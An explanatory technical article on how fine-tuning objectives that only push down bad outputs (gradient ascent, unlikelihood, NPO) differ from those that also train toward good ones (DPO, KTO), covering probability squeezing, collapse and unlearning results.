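# How training away from bad outputs and training toward good ones produce different models

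## What do the two kinds of objective ask a model to do?

Fine-tuning is a further, much smaller round of training for a language model that has already learned to write from a large body of text. Developers use it to change how the model answers people, often to stop it from producing dangerous, private or copyrighted text. The training examples can take two forms. A developer may have only bad outputs, gathered from user reports or red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and train the model to make those outputs less likely. Or each bad output may come with a good one for the same prompt, and training then makes the good one more likely relative to the bad one.

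The choice between training away from bad outputs and training toward good ones affects how much general ability the model keeps, how its internal representations change, and how it handles harms that the training examples never covered. Convenience can also matter, since bad examples are easy to get, while a person often has to spend time writing good ones. Developers of image generators and of models that read both pictures and text face the same choice. Researchers can apply a version of this contrast without retraining, by taking the difference between a model's internal activations on good and bad examples and adding it to the activations while the model runs.

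*Large Language Model Unlearning* (Yao, Xu and Liu, 2023) uses the harmful request "How can I hurt people most efficiently?" A model with no safety training may well continue with "Poison", while a refusal would be "Sorry, I can't help with that." Positive-only training shows the model the request and the refusal but never the harmful answer. A negative-only objective lowers the probability of "Poison" without training the model toward any particular replacement. A paired objective compares "Poison" with the refusal as answers to the same request.

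### Probabilities, pushes and measurements

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the model computes a score, the logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

p(token) = exp(logit of that token) / (sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary)

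The probabilities therefore add up to one, so when one token loses probability, others must gain it. The probability of a longer answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it. This product becomes tiny, so the formulas use logarithms, which turn it into a sum.

Training uses a loss, a number that is low when the model does what the developer intends. The gradient measures how fast the loss changes as each of the model's parameters changes, and each training step moves the parameters slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Parameters affect the output only through the logits, so a convenient way to compare two losses is to work out how strongly each one raises or lowers the logit of a given token.

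Positive-only training minimises the ordinary prediction loss on the refusal:

L = −log p(good)

The loss is zero when the model is certain to refuse in those words, and it grows without limit as the refusal becomes improbable. At the first position, where the model could produce "Sorry" or "Poison", this loss raises the logit of "Sorry" with strength 1 − p(Sorry) and, because of the softmax, also lowers the logit of "Poison" with strength p(Poison). *A Simple Contrastive Learning Objective for Alleviating Neural Text Degeneration* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) therefore describes the ordinary loss as already contrasting the right token with the rest of the vocabulary.

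That contrast operates only at the positions the refusal occupies. A harmful answer runs to paragraphs, and nearly all of its tokens come after a beginning that the refusal doesn't share. In *From Theft to Bomb-Making*, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024) found that refusal training has little effect on these tokens. They fine-tuned Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small open model, on refusals to 100 harmful requests together with 1,000 harmless dialogues, and computed its perplexity on harmful answers to the same requests. Perplexity is the exponential of the average −log p per token. A value of 1 means certainty about every token, and a value of 2 means as much doubt as a coin toss each time. Perplexity was 2.12 after refusal training, compared with 1.96 for a model trained only on the harmless dialogues. These values correspond to typical per-token probabilities of 0.47 and 0.51, so if the refusal-trained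 model began a harmful answer, it would continue almost as readily as the comparison model.

Perplexity on bad answers measures what a model could still write, while the attack success rate is the usual measure of what it does write. This rate is the share of harmful requests that draw a harmful answer, often after an attacker has reworded the request to get around the model's training (a jailbreak). A second model usually judges the answers. The classifier that Zhang, Yang and colleagues used agrees with the correct label about 94.5% of the time, so a gap of two or three points between methods deserves little weight. A model that answered everything with blank space would have a perfect attack success rate of zero, so careful studies also test general ability and over-refusal. Over-refusal means refusing harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a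 frozen computer program. Zhang, Yang and colleagues tested for it with 250 such requests from a benchmark called XSTest.

Much of the vocabulary comes from machine unlearning, the attempt to remove the influence of particular training data from a finished model. The examples to suppress form the forget set, and the examples on which behaviour should stay the same form the retain set. In *Negative Preference Optimization*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024) state the strict goal, that the model should behave as if it had never seen the forget set. Yao and colleagues use a looser goal, in which the forget set represents a general kind of behaviour, such as harmfulness, and its examples need not come from the original training data. Under the strict goal, a fluent but false answer about a forgotten author is a good result, whereas a developer facing the request about hurting people would want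 a refusal.

### Objectives that mention only the bad answer

Gradient ascent is ordinary training in reverse. It climbs the usual prediction loss on the bad answer, which is the same as minimising

L = log p(bad)

In *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that this loss is hard to analyse because it has no lower bound and specifies no target. In the example, any change that makes "Poison" rarer lowers the loss, whatever replaces it. The loss can also keep falling indefinitely, because it depends on the ratio by which the probability falls. Taking "Poison" from one in a million to one in a trillion lowers the loss as much as taking it from 0.5 to one in two million, although no user would notice the first change.

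Yao and colleagues accept that training only on bad examples gives the model no target. They argue that such examples don't show a developer what a good answer looks like, so training can at most stop the bad answers. They count blank space or nonsense as a success on a harmful request. When money is short, they think preventing a damaging answer matters more than producing a polite one. But nothing in the loss confines the effect to harmful requests, and gradient ascent on its own can make the model produce gibberish on every request, which is called catastrophic collapse. Developers have kept using gradient ascent in combination with other loss terms. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026), a survey, lists gradient ascent on the forget set with ordinary training on the retain set among the widely adopted baselines.

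Unlikelihood puts a floor under the loss:

L = −log(1 − p(bad))

The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the bad token's probability reaches zero. The penalty applies to each token separately, so in a longer answer each token has its own minimum. Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*, designed the penalty to reduce repetition, a milder fault than harmful advice. Language models of the time tended to repeat themselves. When the paper's baseline model always picked the most likely next token, 43% of the short word sequences in its text were repeats, against 0.5% in human writing. The bad tokens were the words that had already appeared in the passage, except the true next word.

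Their full training loss was not negative-only, however. It read

L = −α log(1 − p(bad)) − log p(true next token)

with α setting the strength of the penalty, so that at every position the model also received the correct continuation. Welleck and colleagues had a second version, which penalised repeats in the model's own output and contained nothing except the penalty. They alternated that one in equal measure with updates on a loss that did include the correct text. Neither version shows what unlikelihood does when it acts alone.

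### A good answer beside the bad one

Direct preference optimization (DPO) is the standard paired objective. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) derived it in *Direct Preference Optimization* from an older procedure, reinforcement learning from human feedback. In that procedure, a developer trains a model to earn a high reward from a scoring system that imitates human judgements. The model is also penalized for drifting away from a reference model, a frozen copy from before this stage of training. A setting called beta controls how strong the penalty is.

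That problem has an exact solution. The best model's probability for each answer is the reference model's probability multiplied by exp(reward/beta), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Rafailov and colleagues solve this equation for the reward. If the trained model is the best model, an answer's reward equals beta times the logarithm of the ratio of the trained model's probability to the reference model's, plus a quantity that depends only on the prompt. They substitute this expression into the Bradley–Terry model, a standard formula in which the chance that people prefer one answer to another depends only on the difference between the two rewards. Both answers respond to the same prompt, so the quantity that depends on the prompt cancels, a step that requires a pair of answers.

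Write p for the probability under the model in training, q for the probability under the reference model, and R for the ratio p/q. At the start of training R(good) and R(bad) are both 1. The DPO loss is then

L = (1/β) log(1 + (R(bad)/R(good))^β)

Rafailov and colleagues leave out the factor 1/β, which Zhang, Lin and colleagues include so that losses with different values of β stay comparable. The loss falls when the refusal becomes more likely relative to the harmful answer, with each measured against its probability under the reference model. Because the loss depends only on the ratio between them, both answers can become less likely while the loss improves. If the refusal falls to half its original probability and "Poison" falls to a hundredth, the ratio grows by a factor of 50, and the loss improves exactly as much as if the refusal had become 50 times more likely and "Poison" had not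 changed.

Now suppose that nobody has written a refusal. Zhang, Lin and colleagues delete the good answer's term from DPO, which amounts to fixing R(good) at 1, and double the result. This gives negative preference optimization, or NPO:

L = (2/β) log(1 + R(bad)^β)

NPO treats the missing refusal as if its probability stayed at the reference model's value throughout training. Like the unlikelihood loss, the NPO loss can't fall below zero, and it approaches zero as the probability of the bad answer does.

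The gradient shows what the doubling is for. The NPO gradient equals the gradient-ascent gradient multiplied by a weight,

W = 2p^β / (p^β + q^β)

where p and q are the two models' probabilities for the bad answer. On the first step p equals q and W is 1, so NPO and gradient ascent begin identically. As p drops below q, the weight falls towards zero and the push on that example fades. The weight works in the other direction too: if the bad answer were to become much likelier than it was at the start, W would rise towards 2.

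Beta determines how soon the fading begins. As beta approaches zero, the fading disappears and NPO becomes gradient ascent. When beta is close to zero, R^β is close to 1 + β log R, so the NPO loss is approximately (2/β) log 2 + log R(bad). The first term is a constant that has no effect on training. The second is log p(bad) minus another constant, log q(bad), which leaves the gradient ascent objective. Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove this limit for both the loss and its gradient. The fading disappears because any positive number raised to a power near zero is near 1, so in the limit W stays at 1 however far the probability has fallen.

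Wang and colleagues write DPO and NPO in the same form. In this form, a DPO step is the same as a step on the loss −w log p(good) + w log p(bad), where the shared weight w shrinks as the gap between the good and bad outputs widens. An NPO step keeps only the second term, with its own weight.

### The brake, worked on one word

A weight that shrinks as the bad answer becomes less likely reduces the push against that answer, and the effect is large enough to show on a single token. Suppose the reference model gives "Poison" a probability of 0.5 as the entire answer, and training lowers this to 0.05 and then to 0.005. By the end, the token's logit has dropped by about 5.3 relative to the rest. The table gives the downward push on that logit at each stage.

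| Objective | Formula for the push | p = 0.5 | p = 0.05 | p = 0.005 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient ascent | 1 − p | 0.5 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Unlikelihood | p | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.005 |
| NPO, beta 1 | W(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| NPO, beta 0.1 | W(1 − p) | 0.5 | 0.84 | 0.77 |

All four objectives push equally hard at the start. Gradient ascent then pushes about twice as hard on a token that has almost disappeared as it did on one the model chose half the time. It is weakest against tokens the model strongly favors, and its push against a bad token with a probability of 0.99 would be only 0.01. Unlikelihood does the opposite, pushing hard against a confident error and very little once the error is rare. It needs neither a reference model nor a good answer to do this, so the shape of the penalty alone can make the push fade.

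The two NPO rows show that the push depends strongly on beta. With beta at 1, the push has nearly disappeared by the time the probability reaches 0.005, but with beta at 0.1, the default that Rafailov and colleagues give for DPO, it is still stronger at that point than at the start. At this lower setting, the probability would have to shrink by a factor of about 10^20 for W itself to drop to 0.02.

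W depends on the probability of the whole answer. A fall by a factor of 10^20 sounds extreme for one word, but a 100-token answer falls by the same factor when the probability of each token drops by 37%. A given beta therefore slows training late on a one-word answer and quite early on a long one.

DPO's weight also shrinks as the bad answer becomes less likely. If the refusal stays at its reference probability, and the losses carry the factors 2/β and 1/β as above, DPO's weight is exactly half of NPO's: 0.5 at the start, then about 0.01 with beta at 1 or 0.39 with beta at 0.1. The halving matters little in itself, because a larger step size would undo it. Unlike NPO's weight, DPO's also depends on the probability of the good answer, here the refusal. If the refusal became three times as likely over the same period, the weight at beta 1 would drop by roughly another two thirds.

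The objectives also differ in which logits they push. If the refusal were also a single token at the same position, the softmax sum would cancel from the comparison, and DPO would raise the refusal's logit and lower the bad token's with equal force, without directly pushing any other logit. Jiang and colleagues built a token-level loss on this principle, log(1 + exp(logit of bad − logit of good)). DPO reduces to this loss for single tokens when beta is 1 and the reference model assigns all tokens equal probability.

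Including a good example is not enough to keep training stable. Rafailov and colleagues trained a model to raise log p(good) and lower log p(bad) at the same time, but without DPO's weight. When asked to summarise Reddit posts, the model wrote a few words and then repeated "when" over and over. They left this baseline out of their summarisation and dialogue comparisons because its responses were generally meaningless, and they attributed the failure to "unconstrained likelihood minimization".

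The paper calls its baseline "unlikelihood" and cites Welleck and colleagues, but the formula is ordinary training plus gradient ascent, so it lacks the lower bound of zero that −log(1 − p) provides. The evidence is sample outputs and the paper's description, with no measured failure rate, though the arithmetic is consistent with them. As the model learns the good answer, the push toward it, 1 − p(good), shrinks, while the push away from the bad answer, 1 − p(bad), rises toward 1 and stays there. Late in training, nearly all of the push therefore comes from the negative half of the loss.

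The same paired objective can behave like two different methods depending on beta, which controls how strongly DPO keeps the model close to a reference model. Zhang, Yang and colleagues ran DPO with a large beta and again with a small one, on the same 100 pairs of harmful answers and refusals. On Mistral, perplexity on the harmful answers was 82.7 with the large beta and about 20 million with the small one. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, it was 2.71 and 1.4 million. With a small beta, DPO suppressed the harmful text as thoroughly as techniques built for unlearning, so Zhang, Yang and colleagues class it with them. A comparison that reports only whether training used pairs therefore omits a setting that can greatly change the result.

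### Pure and hybrid objectives

A pure negative objective contains only a term on the bad outputs. Few published methods use one alone. Hybrid objectives also train the model on something it should do. The added term can be a refusal term, which supplies a good answer to the harmful request itself, or a retain loss, which trains the model to keep its behaviour on harmless material but doesn't specify what should replace "Poison".

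The full loss in Yao and colleagues' method has three parts, although they advertise the method as needing only negative examples and nobody has to write refusals for it. The first part is gradient ascent on harmful answers. The second trains the model to respond to each harmful request with random, unrelated harmless text, which acts as a meaningless replacement answer. The third penalises any divergence from the original model's predictions on normal questions, measured by KL divergence, a standard gauge of how far one probability distribution lies from another. The rows labelled as gradient ascent in their results table leave out only the random-text part, so they show gradient ascent combined with the third part, which protects general ability, rather than gradient ascent alone.

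The method that Zhang, Yang and colleagues call Safe Unlearning has a term of each kind:

L = α × (NPO-style loss on harmful answers) + γ × (−log p(refusal)) + retain loss

They add refusals because suppression alone would leave the model without a suitable way to handle the request, and a retain loss because training on harmful requests alone might teach it to reject harmless ones. Their versions of positive-only training and DPO use the same refusals and retain loss. This isolates what training on the harmful answers adds, but it also means that none of the three methods has a purely negative objective. The table lists the full losses.

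| Method | Term on the bad output | Good output for the same prompt | Term on harmless data |
|---|---|---|---|
| NPO alone (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) | NPO | None | None |
| NPO with retain loss (Zhang, Lin and colleagues) | NPO | None | Retain loss |
| Gradient ascent (Yao and colleagues) | Gradient ascent | None, or random harmless text | KL penalty |
| Token-level unlikelihood (Welleck and colleagues) | Unlikelihood | True next token | None |
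| Safe Unlearning (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | NPO-style | Refusal | Retain loss |
| DPO with retain loss (Zhang, Yang and colleagues) | DPO, shared with the good output | Refusal | Retain loss |

One further method fits neither column of the original distinction. Kahneman-Tversky optimization, or KTO, learns from good and bad outputs that need not answer the same prompts. Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *KTO*, took the idea from prospect theory, the account by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky of how people weigh gains and losses against a reference point. Each training example is a single output with a label, desirable or undesirable. *SLIME* (2026), a paper on a later preference method, gives the loss in a compact form with one line for each label:

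desirable: λ_D × (1 − σ(β(log R − z)))

undesirable: λ_U × σ(β(log R − z))

Here σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and the two λ values weight the desirable and undesirable examples. R is the same ratio to the reference model as before. Because the examples are not paired, KTO compares log R with z instead of with a second answer. z estimates how far the model has drifted from the reference overall, using prompts and answers deliberately mismatched within a batch, and the training step treats it as a constant. If the model makes a desirable answer likelier through a broad change that makes all similar answers likelier, z rises along with log R and the loss hardly improves. With no desirable examples in the data, only the second line would remain, and KTO would become a negative-only objective with a built-in restraint on its updates.

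KTO's push against a bad output weakens when that output has become very rare, as NPO's does, but also when it has become very likely. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage when labels are noisy, since an example that resists training may be mislabeled. They concede that the model may also ignore hard examples that it needed to learn.

To test whether KTO was benefiting indirectly from paired data, Ethayarajh and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on a dialogue dataset with only one output kept for each prompt, which cut the data by 72%. A GPT-4 judge preferred the model's answers to the dataset's target answers 63% of the time, against 60% for DPO trained on the full pairs. The margins of error overlap, so removing the pairs did no visible harm. The usual advice is to give desirable examples the same total weight as undesirable ones or slightly more, because scores on most benchmarks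 depend more on producing good answers than on avoiding bad ones. For preventing toxic output, Ethayarajh and colleagues suggest that giving undesirable examples more weight may work better.

They also replaced the logistic curve with a straight line, which gives every example a constant weight. The loss then becomes ordinary training on the desirable outputs plus gradient ascent on the undesirable ones, the same combination that had produced the endless "when". On BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult reasoning tasks, the score fell from 52.6 to 6.1, far below the 46.3 the model had scored before this stage of training. Grade-school mathematics fell less, from 53.5 to 42.0, and MMLU, a broad test of factual knowledge, barely moved, from 58.6 to 57.3.

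## Where does the probability go when an output is pushed down?

A negative-only objective takes probability from a bad token without specifying which other tokens should gain it. In practice, the softmax function largely determines where that probability goes, and the formula for a single step of gradient ascent shows how.

Gradient ascent minimises log p(bad). By the definition of softmax, this equals the bad token's logit minus the logarithm of the sum of exp(logit) over the vocabulary. Increasing the bad token's own logit raises log p(bad) at a rate of 1 − p(bad). Increasing the logit of some other token k enlarges the sum, which lowers log p(bad) at a rate of p(k). A training step of size η therefore changes the logits as follows:

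bad token: −η × (1 − p(bad))

any other token k: +η × p(k)

When training pushes one token down, each other token's logit rises in proportion to that other token's current probability. The logit of a token with probability 0.30 rises six times as much as that of a token with probability 0.05, whether or not either would make a good answer.

### A vocabulary of four tokens

Suppose a model can produce only four tokens, A, B, C and D, with probabilities 0.50, 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05, and the step size is 1. The table shows the probabilities that softmax gives for the updated logits.

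| Token | Start | One step against A | Four steps against A | One step against D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.58 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.28 |
| C | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.11 | 0.12 |
| D | 0.05 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.01 |

One training step against A, the model's most likely output, lowers A's logit by 0.5 and raises the logits of the other three outputs by 0.30, 0.15 and 0.05. All three gain probability, and B, whose logit rises the most, gains about three quarters of what A loses.

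A step against D lowers its logit by 0.95, but D had little probability to lose, so its probability falls by only 0.036. A still gains 0.079. More than half of that gain comes from B and C, two tokens unrelated to D, whose logits rose by less than A's.

For small steps, another token gains probability only if its own probability is above a threshold, which is the sum of the squares of all the probabilities minus the probability of the suppressed token. The sum of squares here is 0.365. If A is suppressed, the threshold is negative, so every other token gains. If D is suppressed, the threshold is 0.315, and B falls just short at 0.30. The sum of squares is close to one when a single token dominates and close to zero when probability is spread over a large vocabulary. Other tokens are therefore most likely to lose probability when the model is confident and the suppressed token is rare.

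Repeated steps can turn the harmless case into the harmful one. As A becomes rare, the second step against it lowers the probability of D, and the third lowers that of C as well. After four steps, B has a probability of 0.86, and C and D are both less likely than they were at the start.

The other negative-only objectives redistribute probability in the same pattern but by different amounts. Unlikelihood multiplies all the logit changes by p(bad)/(1 − p(bad)), which is one nineteenth for D, so it barely changes B and C. *Anchored Policy Optimization* (2026), a paper on reinforcement learning, derives a similar update for a loss that lowers the probability itself instead of its logarithm, and attributes models' tendency to settle on a single line of reasoning to that update. NPO's fading weight offers only limited protection here, because it starts at 1 even for an answer that was very unlikely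 before training.

### The squeezing effect

Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, call this flow of probability towards the model's most likely output the squeezing effect. They prove that the suppressed token always loses probability and the most likely remaining token always gains it, for a simplified model in which the features are fixed and only the last layer is trained. Whether the other tokens gain or lose probability depends on the shape of the distribution.

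They illustrated this with a classifier that chooses among 50 classes. When the classes had nearly equal probabilities, suppressing one spread its lost probability evenly over the rest. They then gave the classifier a strong preference for a few classes. Suppressing the favourite moved probability to the other strong candidates and left the weak ones almost unchanged. Suppressing a class with a probability of about one in 100,000 moved probability to the favourite and lowered all the others, including the other strong candidates. The effect was stronger with 1,000 classes, and a language model's vocabulary usually has more than 50,000 tokens. *Gradient-Gated DPO* (2026) repeated these tests and found the same pattern.

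So it matters whether the bad examples are outputs the model would produce. Researchers call such examples on-policy and all others off-policy. A developer who red-teams a model and trains against its actual failures is suppressing text the model readily writes. A developer who takes harmful answers from a public dataset may be suppressing text the model would almost never write, in which case much of the effect of training is to strengthen whatever the model already preferred. The four-step column suggests that the advantage of on-policy examples also wears off, unless the developer keeps collecting new ones or the loss stops lowering their probability.

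Ren and Sutherland looked for squeezing in language models during DPO, which trains toward good answers as well as away from bad ones. They trained small models from the Pythia and Qwen1.5 families on 5,000 pairs of good and bad answers. For 500 of the prompts, they also tracked the log-probability of many other possible answers, such as paraphrases, answers to unrelated questions and random strings of words. All of these eventually became less likely, and so did the good answers. Other researchers call this fall in the probability of good answers likelihood displacement.

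The missing probability went to the model's top choice at each position. Ren and Sutherland fed the model the good answer word by word and added up the log-probabilities of the tokens it ranked highest. Over eight passes through the data, this total rose from −113 to −63. Ordinary fine-tuning on good answers had raised the log-probability of those answers by less, from −130 to −90. The top choices need not form a sensible sentence, since the model predicts each one from the good answer's preceding words, not from its own earlier top choices. Ren and Sutherland think this concentration may explain why models tend to repeat phrases after too much DPO.

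They also tested the explanation by making the bad answers more likely before DPO suppressed them. The usual procedure first fine-tunes a model on the good answers, while their variant was fine-tuned on both the good and the bad. Before DPO, the variant was slightly worse, winning about 47% of comparisons with the standard model. After four passes of DPO, it won 69% according to a GPT-3.5 judge and 60% according to a Claude 3 judge, and its top choices had become less dominant. This is decent evidence that squeezing does practical harm, though the variant also saw twice as many examples in the first stage, and the comparisons left out answers that had degenerated into nonsense.

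The remedy suits answers that are merely second best, but for dangerous material it would mean teaching a model to produce the text in order to suppress it with fewer side effects. In the doctoral thesis *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, Ren (2025) acknowledges this risk and suggests fine-tuning on a variety of acceptable answers instead, to flatten the starting distribution.

### When the runner-up is a paraphrase

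If the suppressed answer was the model's most likely one, the formula predicts that the next most likely answers will gain probability. When a model knows a fact, these answers are often rewordings of it. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Unlearning with LLM Beliefs*, tested this on TOFU, a benchmark in which a model first learns facts about invented authors and must then forget some of them. They applied gradient ascent and NPO, which they define without a retain loss, to a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2.

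One question was which language the author Hsiao Yun-Hwa usually writes in. The original answer was that she writes in English to reach a global audience. NPO cut the probability of the original wording from 0.98 to 0.06, and the model then answered "She mainly writes in English." By the usual measures, which compare wording, the model had largely forgotten the answer.

To see whether this was typical, Li and colleagues collected many answers from the original model and sorted them by probability. A judge model rated the most probable answers as closest in meaning to the one being suppressed. Both gradient ascent and NPO at first made these answers even more probable. Under NPO they stayed that way, and the resulting model's answers were much closer to the original facts than those of a model that had never been trained on the forget set.

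Their remedy also suppresses the model's own likely answers, either as individual tokens or as whole sampled answers. They compared it with NPO on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, using a retain loss in every method. Both brought accuracy on the biology questions close to the 25% expected from guessing. Accuracy on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, fell from 58% to 54% with the version that suppresses whole answers and to 44% with NPO. So a developer can partly prevent probability from moving to the model's other likely answers, but has to sample from the model and assume that its likely answers are all bad.

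### Why pairs don't cancel the effect

The derivation so far covers only the bad output, but DPO also trains toward a good one. When the good and bad outputs are single tokens at the same position, the gradients from the two halves of DPO's loss cancel on every other logit. The experiments show that DPO does squeeze, although by this reasoning it shouldn't.

Ren attributes the discrepancy to the length of real answers. The good and the bad answer follow the same prompt, so the cancellation is exact at the first token. After "Sorry" and "Poison", the model is predicting from two different beginnings, so the positive half cancels little of the negative half. The many small effects add up across the training set. In a toy model that predicts each of 16 tokens from the one before, training on random positive sequences alone made the predictions flatter. Adding equally long negative sequences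 made them more sharply peaked. *Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025) describes squeezing in models that also read images, and traces it to bad answers to which the model already assigns very low probability.

### Tracking the negative part through a whole run

Squeezing suggests that training a model away from one answer in effect trains it toward another, its own next choice. Wang and colleagues accept this for a single training step but doubt that it describes a long run when the loss also includes a positive term. Tracking the probabilities can't settle the question, because both parts of the loss affect them at once.

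They therefore built a test called endpoint probing. After training finishes, they give the final model new prompts and record its answers, the endpoints. Then they go back to saved copies of the model from earlier in the run and ask whether a step on the loss at that moment would have made those final answers more likely. The score is an inner product of two gradients:

score = (gradient of the prediction loss on the endpoints) · (gradient of the training loss)

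A positive score means the step moves the model towards where it eventually ended up, and a negative score means it moves the model away. Because gradients add, the positive and negative parts of a loss each get their own score from the same saved model. Wang and colleagues found an almost perfect correlation between the scores and the actual effect of taking one step.

**NPO.** The first experiment used NPO, a negative-only objective, with no retain loss, on 200 TOFU examples and two sizes of Llama 3.2. The prompts were reworded versions of the questions to forget. The score was positive at every checkpoint over 70 training steps, so suppression kept moving the model in a consistent direction even though the loss specifies no replacement output. A positive score is partly expected, because NPO alone determined where the model ended up, but its steadiness is more informative. On the larger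 model, the angle between the two gradients widened towards a right angle as training went on, so the direction was becoming less consistent.

The DPO experiments used Pythia-2.8B and Qwen3-1.7B, first fine-tuned on ordinary conversations and then trained on UltraFeedback, a collection of preference pairs. For Pythia on new UltraFeedback prompts, the positive part accounted for nearly all of the model's movement toward its final answers, and the negative part had no clear effect. On prompts from a different dataset, the positive part at first moved the model toward its final answers while the negative part moved it away. The two parts switched roles later in training, between steps 120 and 150 for Qwen.

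The swap still occurred when the endpoints were random samples instead of the model's top choices. It also appeared in a single run of online DPO, which draws fresh pairs from the model during training. Wang and colleagues suggest that the negative part's late contribution may help DPO carry over to unfamiliar prompts. Those prompts were still ordinary requests for help, so the result doesn't extend to new kinds of harm.

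Proximal policy optimization (PPO) and group relative policy optimization (GRPO) are reinforcement learning methods, in which the model writes answers and a scoring system rates them. PPO makes tokens more or less likely depending on whether they led to a better result than expected. GRPO compares several answers to the same prompt and makes those that score below the group's average less likely. Wang and colleagues tested PPO on the same two models they used for DPO. They tested GRPO on software function calls with Gemma 4, on simulated retail customer service with a Qwen3.5 model, and on mathematics with a small Qwen3 model.

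In all of these, the positive part moved the model towards its final answers and the negative part moved it away. In PPO, both effects were substantial but nearly cancelled. Wang and colleagues think this opposition sustains exploration by keeping the model from settling too early on answers that already score well. They concede that the score can't show whether the model found anything better as a result.

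Training on the model's own outputs does not by itself explain the difference from DPO, since online DPO also does this and behaves like ordinary DPO. Distillation in which a small model writes answers and a stronger one grades each token also behaves partly like ordinary DPO. In that distillation, the negative part pointed towards the final answers throughout.

### A target or a restraint?

Wang and colleagues tested whether each half of the DPO loss helps during the period when it points away from the final answers. In one experiment, they removed the negative part early in training. In another, they took partly trained models and continued without the positive part. Both changes lowered the model's win rate against its own version from before DPO, with GPT-5.5 as the judge. They conclude that the opposing half acts as a regulariser, which stops the other half from going too far. The late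 experiment has another possible explanation, because removing the positive part leaves negative-only training, which can do damage for other reasons.

They then designed versions of the three methods that vary the balance over time. Controlled DPO uses the loss

L = 2(1 − λ) × (positive part) + 2λ × (negative part)

and moves λ from 0 to 1 over a chosen stretch of training. It starts as training on good answers only, passes through ordinary DPO at λ = 1/2, and can finish as training on bad answers only. On Qwen3-1.7B ordinary DPO won 72% of comparisons, while a range of alternative schedules won between 84% and 88%. On Llama-3-8B the figures were 67% for ordinary DPO and 70% to 78% for the alternatives. Wang and colleagues didn't correct for length, and automatic judges tend to favour longer answers.

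These gains seem to conflict with the removal experiments. If the opposing half is a useful restraint, a schedule that phases it out should hurt. Timing may explain the conflict, because the early removal was judged on models from partway through training, while the schedules were judged on the best checkpoint of a whole run. That checkpoint may also come from before the schedule reaches its negative-only end. There is better evidence that changing the balance helps than there is for why it helps.

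For PPO and GRPO, the controlled versions leave the positive part unchanged and multiply the negative part by a factor. The factor may dip periodically, stay constant or, in GRPO, rise as the model solves more of its tasks. All the controlled versions beat their standard counterparts on average over three runs. But the schedule chosen for function calls never weakened the negative part by more than 0.1%, and the one for PPO on Qwen3-1.7B never by more than 1%. It is hard to see how such small changes could improve a model, and chance seems at least as likely to explain the gains. The schedule for PPO on Llama-3-8B is a stronger test because it periodically removed 99% of the negative part.

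The two accounts of suppression mostly describe different losses. When the loss includes only bad examples, the implicit target is the better description, and the outcome depends on what the model ranks next. If the next-ranked answer after "Poison" is a refusal, suppression may produce a refusal, but if it is "Toxins", the developer has gained very little. This could also help explain why training only on wrong answers can improve reasoning, in cases where the next-ranked answer is often correct. When the loss also includes a good answer, the positive part keeps changing which answer ranks next, and suppression may act as a restraint for much of the run.

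A one-step analysis gives the direction and size of the push on every token at one position, and this is exact for a softmax output. It doesn't cover how the same step affects other prompts through the shared parameters, or how the features change over thousands of steps. Endpoint probing repeats a one-step measurement at intervals, so it has some of the same limits. Wang and colleagues prove that a score keeps its sign between checkpoints if the model moves little enough, but they don't establish that their runs met this condition. These limits matter most for gradient ascent. In the TOFU runs of Li and colleagues, the likeliest alternatives gained probability at first, as the formula predicts. Then they lost probability too, and the model eventually answered questions by repeating the word "always".

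## Which objective damages general ability?

When Zhang, Lin and colleagues ran gradient ascent with no other loss term, the model's general ability soon dropped to zero and its answers turned into gibberish. They called this failure catastrophic collapse. A collapsed model might, for example, answer questions by repeating "always". They designed NPO to prevent collapse, and in their experiments it mostly did. Later comparisons agree that gradient ascent is the riskiest choice, but they find much less difference between NPO and DPO.

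### Why gradient ascent runs away

Gradient ascent has no lower bound on its loss, and it pushes hardest when the bad token is already very unlikely. Once the model has stopped writing "Poison", further steps hardly affect its reply to the harmful request. They still change parameters the model uses for grammar, arithmetic and answering other questions, and the loss has no term that measures this damage.

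Zhang, Lin and colleagues prove how fast the two losses drift in a much simpler model, a logistic classifier that chooses between two labels. They assume that the classifier has at least as many weights as there are examples to forget, and that the examples are different enough for a step on one to barely affect the others. They measure drift as the total change in the logits of the forget examples. After t steps of size η on n examples, it grows roughly as follows:

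gradient ascent: drift ≈ C × ηt / √n

NPO: drift ≈ C × √n × log(1 + C′ηt / n)

C and C′ are different constants. Doubling the number of steps doubles the drift under gradient ascent but adds only a roughly fixed amount under NPO, because NPO's weight shrinks as the bad answer becomes less likely.

Gradient ascent lowers the logit of a single answer that was already unlikely before training more than NPO does. With a step size of 0.1, gradient ascent lowers it by about 100 in 1,000 steps and by 1,000 in 10,000 steps. Over the same numbers of steps, NPO lowers it by 5.3 and 7.6 with beta at 1, and by 29 and 53 with beta at 0.1, so a small beta provides much less protection.

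The theorem only partly explains collapse. NPO slows the drift but doesn't stop it, because a logarithm keeps growing. The theorem also covers only the forget examples, so evidence linking the drift to lost ability elsewhere has to come from experiments. The proof assumes plain gradient descent, but the language-model experiments used AdamW, an optimiser that rescales updates according to the recent size of the gradients.

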